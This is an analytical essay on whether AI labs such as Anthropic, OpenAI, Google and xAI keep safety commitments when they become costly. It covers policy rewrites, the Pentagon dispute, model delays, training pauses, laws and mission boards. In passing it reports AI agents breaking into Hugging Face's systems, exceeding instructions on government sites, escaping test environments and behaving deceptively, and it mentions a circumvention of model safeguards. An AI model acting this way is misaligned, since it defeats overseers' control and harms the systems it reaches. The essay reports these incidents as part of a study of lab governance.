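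Companies that missed their climate targets had a similar reason to avoid bad news. Under Karnofsky's solution, a Risk Report can conclude that a model is dangerous without obliging Anthropic to do anything drastic, so its writers have less reason to shade their findings.

But the findings also matter less. Anthropic could instead have kept the consequence and let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic said no established organisations did this kind of review. Williams and Freund replied that Anthropic could help create such organisations by promising to use them.

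### People who thought the policy was binding

Many critics were angrier about what Anthropic had let people believe than about the new policy. Some said that when they worried that Anthropic was speeding up AI development, employees repeatedly told them that the policy bound the company and that they should hold the company to account. Others said that people had made career decisions because of the pause commitment.

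Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, though he points out that the company could always revise the policy and that the text mentioned the exception for rivals. Still, an exception that a company might use in extreme circumstances is different from a rule that applies only if rivals cooperate. Under the old policy, Anthropic needed a reason to lower its strict safeguards, but now it needs a reason to go beyond weaker promises.

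Williams and Freund, whose post gives their own views and not GovAI's, disliked the change at first but became more positive as they studied it. They thought dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other labs might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. They also noted that an actual pause would have been a credible warning to the world, whereas a report that admitted high risk while justifying a release would attract far less attention.

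Yet they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. If it would not keep the promise, it could only use the exception later or withdraw the promise openly, and they preferred the second. They particularly valued the Risk Reports because no other leading lab explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. Their main reservation was that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from the public reports.

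### Whether the promise had become too expensive

In 2024 Hermle and Leicht predicted that AI companies would discard safety policies like Anthropic's once they became inconvenient. Anthropic's revision of its policy partly supports this prediction. The company kept the safeguards it had already built and dropped the promise that could have made it lose its competitive position. It had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place "at reasonable costs", though these were not trivial. Karnofsky says that many parts of the company had to work together to build the filters into its products, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and decide who should get an exemption.

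A long pause would have cost far more. At Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026, a three-month delay would have cost $1.4 billion to $6.8 billion by the earlier estimates. Anthropic also earned most of its revenue from models less than six months old, so a year-long pause would have left it with no models that new to sell for half the year.

Cost explains some of the smaller changes less well. Anthropic stopped requiring a written case about misalignment, which would have cost little to produce, although the Risk Reports cover some of the same material. Williams and Freund also suggest inexpensive promises Anthropic could have added, such as a minimum number of staff for its Roadmap goals or board approval before releasing any model above a certain capability. Anthropic may have wanted more freedom. Karnofsky argues that rigid promises can force a company to work on the wrong risks,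 and he thinks the old policy led Anthropic to focus too much on protecting model weights and too little on more ordinary security.

The main change was that the expensive part of the promise, which had seemed remote in 2023, was now perhaps two years away. This was not quite a reversal of the business case, because nobody had claimed that a long pause would be profitable, and customers were still interested in safety.

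Karnofsky says he wants as much risk reduction as possible "per unit of business pain". A board that thinks this way will accept some losses for safety, but not unlimited ones. It resembles the board in the worked example, which closed a programme it believed in once the yearly loss grew too large. Anthropic had justified its policy mainly by the danger of AI, not by profit, and still dropped the most expensive part. So a moral justification does not seem enough to protect a commitment whose cost keeps rising.

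The motive is hard to determine, because a lab that cared only about safety might have made the same choice. If a pause would have let careless rivals take the lead, both profit and safety favoured dropping the promise. The safety argument is much less convincing to anyone who doubts that those rivals would be worse.

### The threshold Anthropic reached in November

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced it had reached its threshold for automated AI research on 10 November 2026, less than nine months after the rewrite, in an amendment to its share prospectus. To meet the threshold, the pace of AI progress must double, and it must be plausible that AI's own contribution to research accounts for much of the acceleration. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold, for a combined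 ninefold gain. At double the pace, two such years of progress would happen in one, for an 81-fold gain.

Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on anything it had observed in current models. In August it had said the acceleration was less than twofold. METR saw the private version of that report and calculated from its figures that the acceleration was 1.97-fold, according to Zinner. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

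Anthropic had also changed the definition on 8 July, a week before the date that METR examined. It specified that AI progress has to speed up overall, so the threshold would not apply if AI tools made research much faster but other causes slowed it by as much. The company said it wanted to detect the start of rapid self-improvement, which is a sensible aim, and there is no evidence that the old wording would have produced a different answer in August. But with an estimate of 1.97 against a limit of 2, small changes to the definition can decide the result.

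The old policy had a very similar threshold, and Karnofsky says crossing it would have required a pause or slowdown. If that policy had still applied in November, Anthropic would have had to stop, use its exception for rivals or find a reason not to declare the threshold met. The current policy requires Anthropic to carry out its plans for security research, record-keeping and alignment tests, and report on them. The finding also brings the promises about competitors closer to applying, since they depend on Anthropic having a highly capable model or being about to develop one.

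Karnofsky's supporters can say he predicted this, because Anthropic declared the threshold met based on a forecast when it could have waited for firmer evidence, while his critics can say the pause commitment disappeared shortly before it would have mattered. These claims are compatible, since Karnofsky wrote in February that he wanted to change the policy well before the last possible moment, which he thought might come fairly soon.

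Anthropic still chose to delay work on its models after it was no longer obliged to pause. Lotz reports that the company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it paused the general release of new advanced models. Six weeks is far shorter than the pause Karnofsky had feared, and Amodei continues to call stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

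The Roadmap's non-binding goals have also produced some results. One goal was to build an internal system that could find ways around Anthropic's biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outside hackers it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished the system in October 2026, almost three months early. But Anthropic chose these goals partly because it thought it could achieve them, so meeting them is weak evidence of what it would do if a goal became very expensive.

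### OpenAI's computing power and safety framework

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a new Superalignment team over four years. The team would study how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

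This promise covered only a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023, so it would have taken a smaller share of the total as OpenAI's supply grew. If the supply doubled every year, the share would fall to 10% after one year and 2.5% after three. The promise failed in the first year, when it was hardest to keep. Chips were scarce and ChatGPT was growing quickly, so any chips that went to the team were unavailable for training or running products.

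In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its frontier safety framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another lab releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Without the clause, OpenAI might have had to hold back a product while a competitor sold a similar one. The clause resembles the exception that Anthropic had widened six months earlier.

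In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI's safety framework required safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself at that level of capability, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. If so, OpenAI may have broken a new California law that requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which it thought GPT-5.3-Codex could not do.

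Under the stricter interpretation, OpenAI would have had to add the safeguards or wait until they were ready. Waiting would have been unwelcome, since Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day. OpenAI therefore had a motive to prefer the looser reading, but that doesn't show the reading was wrong. When a framework contains an unclear condition, the company can decide what it meant after learning the commercial consequences of each interpretation.

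### Google's weapons pledge and xAI's honesty limit

In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google promised not to design AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025 it removed the list of uses it had ruled out. Its executives wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead in AI development.

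The cost of the pledge is hard to estimate. In 2018 Google decided not to bid for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. The contract would have brought in at most about $1 billion a year, or 0.7% of Google's parent company's revenue at the time. In July 2025, after Google had dropped the pledge, the Pentagon awarded it an AI contract worth up to $200 million, but the old principles might have allowed this too, since they permitted military work that did not involve weapons. Google could easily have afforded to give up these sums. It may have dropped the pledge because it expected much larger contracts later, wanted better relations with the new administration, or had changed its mind about military work.

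In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI said it would release a model only if the model was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. This standard was lenient, and at first xAI had to do almost nothing to meet it, because Grok 4 had a dishonesty rate of 43%. By November 2025 one version of Grok 4.1 had reached 49%, so another small increase would have forced xAI to retrain a model, delay it or change the rule.

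Unlike Anthropic's thresholds, a fixed limit like this lets outsiders see when a company is approaching it. But a limit well above the current score requires no improvement. Here the rate rose by six percentage points while xAI remained in full compliance.

### Grades from outsiders

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of independent experts uses public documents and the companies' survey answers to grade AI labs. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while the other five companies got no better than a D. None of the eight scored above a D for its plans to control AI that might threaten humanity. Because the index covers many kinds of conduct, a lab can earn a respectable overall grade without a credible plan for controlling such AI, which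 is the most expensive problem.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping a different set of promises. The companies had agreed to eight commitments in 2023 and 2024, including outside testing and better security. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%.

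The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, with an average score of 17% and zeros for 11 of the 16. The study could count only what companies had made public, so some may have had good security that they chose not to describe. But customers gain little from this protection and can hardly check it. Karnofsky also thought Anthropic could not achieve the higher levels of it in time without a pause.

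## AI safety decisions kept at a commercial cost

On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic's policy without the pause commitment took effect, Dario Amodei met Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War. Hegseth gave him until 27 February to let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. The company had withdrawn one safety commitment and kept another under heavy pressure in the same week. Over the following months, Anthropic and OpenAI made further decisions that seem to have cost them money. These cases are evidence against the view that labs abandon safety commitments when they become expensive, although some of the decisions probably cost less than they appear to have.

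### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security customers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, explains that Anthropic's contracts still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause into its AI contracts. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that it supported every lawful national security use except the two its contracts prohibited. It was therefore keeping a narrow restriction that its contracts already contained.

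The contract Anthropic lost was worth $200 million, according to Huxiu's *从离开OpenAI，到拒绝五角大楼，Anthropic的四个侧面* (2026). Particle News put the company's annualised revenue in February at roughly $14 billion, so the contract equalled about five days' revenue.

The punishment was potentially much more expensive. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a "supply chain risk", which also kept contractors from building it into the Pentagon's systems. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models and promised that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider". That suggests Anthropic had been its main supplier, which could have led to larger contracts later.

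Courts have disagreed about whether the government could do this. Nolan reported that a federal court in California found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its right to free speech. *Anthropic IPO Preview* dates the ruling to 27 August. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk under a 2018 procurement law.

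On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (*Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, Bot Mutiny, 2026). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026), published on 20 November, said the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. If the designation stands, other labs that refuse a Pentagon demand will have to expect to lose much more than the contract under discussion.

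### Whether the refusal won or lost customers

By the start of June, Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen to $47 billion, more than three times the February figure, and investors had just valued the company at about $965 billion. The refusal did not drive away most of its customers.

It's much less clear that the refusal attracted customers. Huxiu attributes much of Anthropic's commercial success to its programming tool, Claude Code, and a company could buy Claude to write software without having an opinion about the Pentagon. The publicity may have helped, but Anthropic was growing very quickly anyway.

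There is no good count of lost customers either. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that some buyers might demand extra contractual protection. But companies routinely include such warnings in a prospectus.

Anthropic could use its own sales records to compare defence contractors with similar companies that do no government work. If the contractors' spending on Claude grew more slowly after March, the difference would be a rough measure of what the designation cost. Any gain in reputation would be harder to measure, because every customer heard about the refusal at the same time.

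Some of Anthropic's investors thought Amodei had handled the dispute badly. Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a translation of a report by The Information, describes complaints that he ignored the advice of experienced technology executives. One investor thought he was more like a religious leader than a chief executive. Their objections are some evidence that he was not simply following a plan to make money, since they had a large stake in the company's profits. But they could have been wrong about what was profitable, and others invested $65 billion in the company that spring.

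### Two models held back

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was very good at finding weaknesses in software, to selected organisations that could use it to repair their own systems. In June it offered the public Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra guardrails. If a request looked dangerous, Fable passed it to an older model.

Anthropic seems to have made a new decision to delay Mythos rather than following an existing commitment. Its revised policy promised a delay only for models past its threshold for automating AI research, and the company did not say until November that it had reached that threshold. Amodei later listed the Mythos delay among choices that had helped safety and cost the company money. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the list.

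The delay may have cost more than the Pentagon contract. If Anthropic's annualised revenue averaged $30 billion that spring, and a general release of Mythos would have raised it by a tenth, waiting two months would have cost $500 million. However, Particle News reported that demand was already straining Anthropic's supply of computing power. A company that can't serve all its existing customers loses less by withholding a new product, because it would have struggled to supply it.

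Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions on Amodei's list were expensive, but thinks that other considerations, which the public could not see, forced Anthropic to make several of them. The shortage of computing power may have been one of these considerations.

Anthropic also gained publicity. Mike Masnick wrote on Techdirt that its warnings about Mythos were either the greatest marketing hype ever or an appropriate level of caution, and more likely somewhere in between. Caution could also help a lab avoid having to withdraw a product because of weak safeguards, as any lab could see after the June release. Days after that release, someone found a way around the models' safeguards, the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut off access to both.

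In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. If the two models would have sold about equally well, OpenAI lost a few weeks of sales and whatever it had spent on the first one.

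OpenAI's decision had a better business case than the Mythos delay. Customers do not want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI was partly protecting its reputation for reliability. Mythos worked well for the people who would have paid for it, and it mainly endangered people whose software someone might attack. The Mythos delay is therefore better evidence that a lab will accept a loss to protect outsiders. It isn't clear that a published rule required either decision.

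### OpenAI's training pauses

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week halt to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it meant to release. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* adds that OpenAI's largest planned run remained on hold while smaller ones continued.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for the decision. In July, OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, during what was supposed to be an internal test. OpenAI also had early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might meet the "Critical" threshold for hacking in its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Of the 2026 decisions to hold back a model or its training, this is the one a lab tied most closely to a published commitment.

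OpenAI's competitive position made the pause more expensive. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, cites reports that OpenAI's revenue grew 18% between the first and second quarters, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was over $11.5 billion, and some of OpenAI's shareholders were disappointed. Altman said the next model was still coming soon but that the pause would affect later ones, so most of the cost would come after the initial press coverage.

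The new safeguards also have a running cost. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Unlike the cost of a two-week pause, this cost continues for as long as OpenAI keeps the programme, and it rises as the company does more training. A company under financial pressure may find monitoring harder to sustain than an occasional pause.

Outsiders cannot easily check why OpenAI paused, because a company with a disappointing model could make the same announcement as one with a dangerous model. Some commenters quoted by Liu suspected that safety could become an excuse for a training run that was going badly.

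The second pause, in September, is harder to explain this way because it followed embarrassing admissions. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company had just disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching federal websites. Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) adds that on 20 September another agent had used a gap in its network restrictions to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would not restart the run in which this happened, so it gave up some of the computation it had already done.

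But OpenAI also needed to show regulators and the public that it was responding. ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid developer service kept running throughout, which protected the company's current revenue. Anthropic, whose models had also escaped from external testing environments, moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability and paused non-essential training. That probably slowed some of the work its customers pay for, although they would also benefit from more reliable models.

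### The September statements

On 12 September, the leaders of the four best-known American labs endorsed slower AI development within nine hours of each other. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) in the morning. Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed soon afterwards, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in the evening that "the direction is correct", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

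Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do, and could do it better as a private company. Of the day's statements, this one looked likely to cost OpenAI the most money, but it may also have been a poor time to sell, because losses were rising and growth lagged behind a rival's. Anthropic carried on with its own share sale, and people familiar with its plans also cited safety, telling reporters that the stricter disclosure rules for public companies suited its safety commitments.

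Amodei's essay proposed three steps. Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and governments would negotiate with China and other authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei said some kinds of agreement between labs would need government support for legal reasons, and the statements provoked an antitrust lawsuit. He also argued that American labs would create a security risk if they slowed down by more than their lead over China.

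David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that favour the regulated companies.

At the end of November, Amodei announced a small further step. For 14 days after training a model more capable than its predecessors, Anthropic would not use it for research on improving future models. If the company's six-week delay in training its next model pushed back the release by the same amount, it would cost between $0.6 billion and $3.1 billion, based on the earlier estimates of the weekly cost of waiting. Together these steps were more than Mowshowitz had expected a month earlier, when he concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down alone.

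On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web, a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to work with OpenAI but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. OpenAI was proposing an agreement among several labs, not a unilateral promise to keep its own models below a limit.

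| Measure | What a lab has done alone | What waits for others |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside the company | Anthropic has begun working with them | A legal requirement for every leading lab |
| A wait before a new model helps to build the next one | Anthropic waits 14 days, as an experiment | A wait of 60–90 days, set by law |
| Slower training | Anthropic delayed one model by at least six weeks; OpenAI paused twice | Limits on the pace of the whole industry |
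| A ceiling on capability | Nothing yet | OpenAI's proposed agreement |
| An understanding with China | Beyond any lab's power | Negotiations between governments |

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's own wait, shown in the second row, is much shorter than the 60–90 days Amodei wants the law to require. It is roughly a sixth to a quarter as long as the wait Anthropic thinks all labs should observe. A lab that waits alone gives its rivals time to catch up, so a shorter wait makes commercial sense. It also leaves most of Amodei's proposal dependent on competitors or Congress.

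Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had already argued that labs needed to stop, not just slow down. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he called the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. If AI were six generations of Claude away from a far more dangerous level, he supposed for argument's sake, the waits would add up to only 12 weeks. Anthropic's researchers can also keep using the previous model during each wait, so their work would slow but not stop. Amodei called the wait a "first small step".

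Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, so investors did not treat the delay as a serious loss. They may have thought it was too short to matter, or expected regulators to be friendlier to a company that had acted first.

### Four explanations

Moral conviction explains the Pentagon refusal better than it explains the other decisions. The government was punishing restraint, so a company that mainly feared the government would have accepted Hegseth's terms, which would also have pleased some investors. But conviction did not stop Anthropic from dropping its pause commitment that same week. The difference may be that Anthropic could afford to lose a $200 million contract, and even much of its government business, but was unwilling to lose its place among the leading labs. If so, its founders, like the board in the worked example, would accept losses for safety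 only up to a limit.

Listing costly decisions cannot establish how much money Anthropic would give up for safety. Amodei wrote his list in reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, who had criticised Anthropic with nine examples, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei said that these two were ordinary business and predated his call for a slower pace, and he accepted that Anthropic could have handled three of the others better. Each of them chose examples that suited his argument. Anthropic's own estimates of what each decision would cost would be more informative, as would a record of any safety measures it rejected as too expensive.

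Long-run profit could explain more of the record than Amodei's list suggests. OpenAI had an ordinary commercial reason to withhold an unreliable model, and Anthropic may have expected the Mythos delay to impress businesses and governments. Profit is a poor explanation only if managers expected to lose money over the long run and went ahead anyway. Forecasts written before the decision would help show this, but revenue figures published afterwards can't, because a company may make money from a decision it expected to be expensive.

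Calling on everyone to slow down also has a commercial explanation. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei published his essay. If every lab slowed equally, the leader would keep its lead. This explains Amodei's position better than Altman's or Musk's, since they were trying to catch up. A trailing lab might prefer a ceiling on capability, because the most advanced lab would reach it first.

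Fear of regulation would explain the September statements well. Berkowitz thought publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Congressional elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were demanding action, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced AI. Three days later, OpenAI backed a House bill to put outside evaluators inside the labs, as Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. A company that expects to be regulated anyway has good reason to support rules it can accept.

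Fear of regulation is a weaker explanation for OpenAI's August pause, which came before the September rush in Congress, although the Hugging Face incident had already alarmed people. President Trump said in late September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". If Congress also loses interest and the labs keep paying for their monitoring and outside evaluators, fear of regulation will look less important, but it will look more important if the labs quietly cut both.

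Pressure from staff is harder to see because much of it happens in private. Huxiu reports that 44 people had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and nine the other way, and that Anthropic lost two people when Meta was offering very high salaries. If Anthropic abandoned its principles, employees who joined because of them might leave, which would make the decision more damaging to the company. But Anthropic's value was rising so fast that its staff also had a strong financial reason to stay.

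Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz liked this but worried that candidates might praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the rival about what recruits value. Resignations and internal petitions would be better evidence, especially if they came shortly before a lab changed its mind. If staff pressure matters most, labs would probably also be less careful about risks their employees don't know about.

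Anthropic's delayed training run may soon help distinguish between these explanations. The company postponed the run from November to January while its models were among the best available, so waiting put relatively little business at risk. Suppose that before January a rival released a much better model, Congress showed no sign of acting, and Anthropic's safety work was still unfinished. If Anthropic then extended the delay, neither profit nor fear of regulation would explain the decision well, though staff pressure still might. If it instead started the run early, that would suggest it had waited mainly because it had little business to lose.

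## What holds a commitment in place when profit does not

A lab that voluntarily delays a model can release it as soon as the delay becomes too expensive. Governments and founders have tried to prevent this by making it more expensive for a company to drop a safety programme than to keep it, or by giving the decision to people who gain nothing from dropping it. Most of the evidence on how well these methods work comes from outside AI, because the laws and trusts that apply to labs are new.

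### Laws for platforms that cut safety staff

When Twitter dismissed most of its safety engineers in 2022–23, the EU's main law on platform safety, the Digital Services Act, did not yet apply to it. Since August 2023, the Act has covered the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year, these platforms must assess the risks they create, including the spread of illegal content, and take reasonable measures to reduce those risks. They must also pay for an independent audit and publish how many moderators they have for each EU language. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue for breaking these rules.

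Since March 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required platforms to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine them up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Senior managers can face prosecution in some cases, for example if their company withholds information.

Neither law sets a minimum number of staff. A platform may replace moderators with software if it still manages the risks properly. That is reasonable, since headcount is a poor measure of safety, but a regulator must then show that the remaining measures are inadequate, which is much harder than counting employees.

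The Commission's case against X shows how slow this can be. The Commission opened formal proceedings in December 2023 and asked X about its moderators the following May, because X's own transparency report showed almost 20% fewer moderators than six months earlier, covering seven EU languages instead of 11. X would probably not have published those figures voluntarily. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Act, for a misleading blue checkmark, a poor archive of advertisements, and obstructing researchers who wanted public data. It had still not reached a decision on how X handled illegal content.

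Even if the fine had been for the staff cuts, it would have been too small to reverse them. It was roughly $140 million, or seven months of the $240 million a year that X may have saved. A fine that X expected to pay every year would have been a much stronger reason to keep the staff. The maximum fine for Meta would be nearly $10 billion, more than the company expected to spend each year on verifying all its advertisers, but a fine only deters a company that thinks the Commission would impose it. Later in December 2025, the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Act, from entering the country, accusing him of pressing American platforms to censor speech. A regulator facing such retaliation may prefer modest fines.

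### Laws that enforce a lab's own framework

Lawmakers have mostly required AI labs to write a frontier safety framework and keep to it, rather than telling them which safeguards to use (Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project). California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but labs can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory.

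| Rule | What a lab must do | Maximum fine | Can the lab weaken its framework? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents | $1 million per violation | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Write a framework, follow it, and not proceed if a model exceeds the lab's own risk limits | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater, under the AI Act | Yes, but it must explain the change to the EU's AI Office |

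The American fines are tiny compared with the cost of waiting. By the lower of the earlier estimates, a delayed release would cost Anthropic $105 million a week, or $1 million about every hour and a half. The European maximum, 3% of annual sales, is more serious. It would be about $2 billion if Anthropic's sales stayed at their third-quarter level for a year. Anthropic would lose as much from a delay of four to 19 weeks. A lab that broke the California law might also lose contracts or face shareholder lawsuits, which would add to its exit cost.

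A bigger problem is that a lab can avoid breaking its framework by promising less. Anthropic had publicly supported SB 53. But shortly before the law took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law's requirements and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. Gallagher complains that the compliance framework is much thinner. It defines levels of risk but doesn't bind Anthropic to particular safeguards at each level. The detailed promises are therefore in the voluntary policy, which the law doesn't enforce, and Anthropic was able to drop its pause commitment from it less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect.

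Any company's lawyers would probably have advised keeping the voluntary policy separate from the legally binding one. SB 53 penalizes a lab for breaking a promise but not for failing to make one, so every ambitious commitment in the legal document adds legal risk. If Anthropic had been allowed only one document, it might have deleted the ambitious parts. Having two let it publish goals that it wasn't sure of meeting. But outsiders can easily mistake the voluntary policy for the binding one, as many people had already done with the pause commitment.

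Labs also decide for themselves whether they have kept their promises. In August 2025, a week after xAI set its 50% limit on dishonesty, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to coding models. In February 2026, Google released a much stronger version of its Deep Think reasoning mode and at first told the Midas Project that its evaluations of an earlier model covered the new version. Google later said it had done additional tests. Both explanations may be defensible, but no independent body had to accept them before the models came out.

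### Benefit corporations and mission boards

A public benefit corporation is a US company form whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The legal form protects directors who give up some profit for safety, since an ordinary shareholder can't easily argue that they had no right to. But it doesn't require them to give up any profit, because it "prescribes a balancing act, not an outcome" (Vonk, 2026, *Anthropic goes public*).

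The balancing duty is also hard to enforce. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for neglecting it, so someone harmed by a model has no such right. Shareholders can also vote to turn the company back into an ordinary corporation.

Before Anthropic's share sale, Axios suggested that some investors might pay less for a company with a duty to a public purpose. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above its first proposed range of $70 to $78. Demand for AI shares could have hidden a discount, or investors may not have expected the public purpose to cost them much.

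The French food company Danone shows what can happen when investors become impatient. In June 2020 more than 99% of its voting shareholders agreed to make it an *entreprise à mission*, a legal form that writes social and environmental goals into a company's articles. Emmanuel Faber, the chairman and chief executive, told them they had toppled a statue of Milton Friedman. In March 2021 the board removed him, after the investors Bluebell Capital and Artisan Partners complained that Danone's returns were worse than its rivals'.

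Danone kept its mission and its new legal form after the board removed Faber. A committee continued to monitor progress towards the goals, but it had no power over the board's choice of chief executive. Investors had complained mainly about Danone's performance and Faber's leadership, so his removal isn't evidence that shareholders turned against the mission. It does show that writing a mission into a company's articles won't protect the executive who believes in it, and a successor may interpret the same words in a way that costs the company less.

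Ben & Jerry's had a stronger arrangement. When Unilever bought the ice-cream company in 2000, it agreed that an independent board would protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever, which controlled the finances, sold the Israeli business to a local licensee, who kept selling there. The board sued but failed to get an injunction, and the two sides settled in December 2022.

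The board and Unilever were soon in court again. In 2024 the board accused Unilever of stopping it from speaking about Gaza, and later of removing the brand's chief executive over its activism. In December 2025 the brand's new owner, Magnum, introduced term limits for directors, which forced out the board's chair. The board had an enforceable contract and was willing to use it, so it could make conflict expensive and embarrassing for the owner. But although the board controlled what the brand stood for, the owner controlled the money, the staff, the assets and, in the end, the board's own rules.

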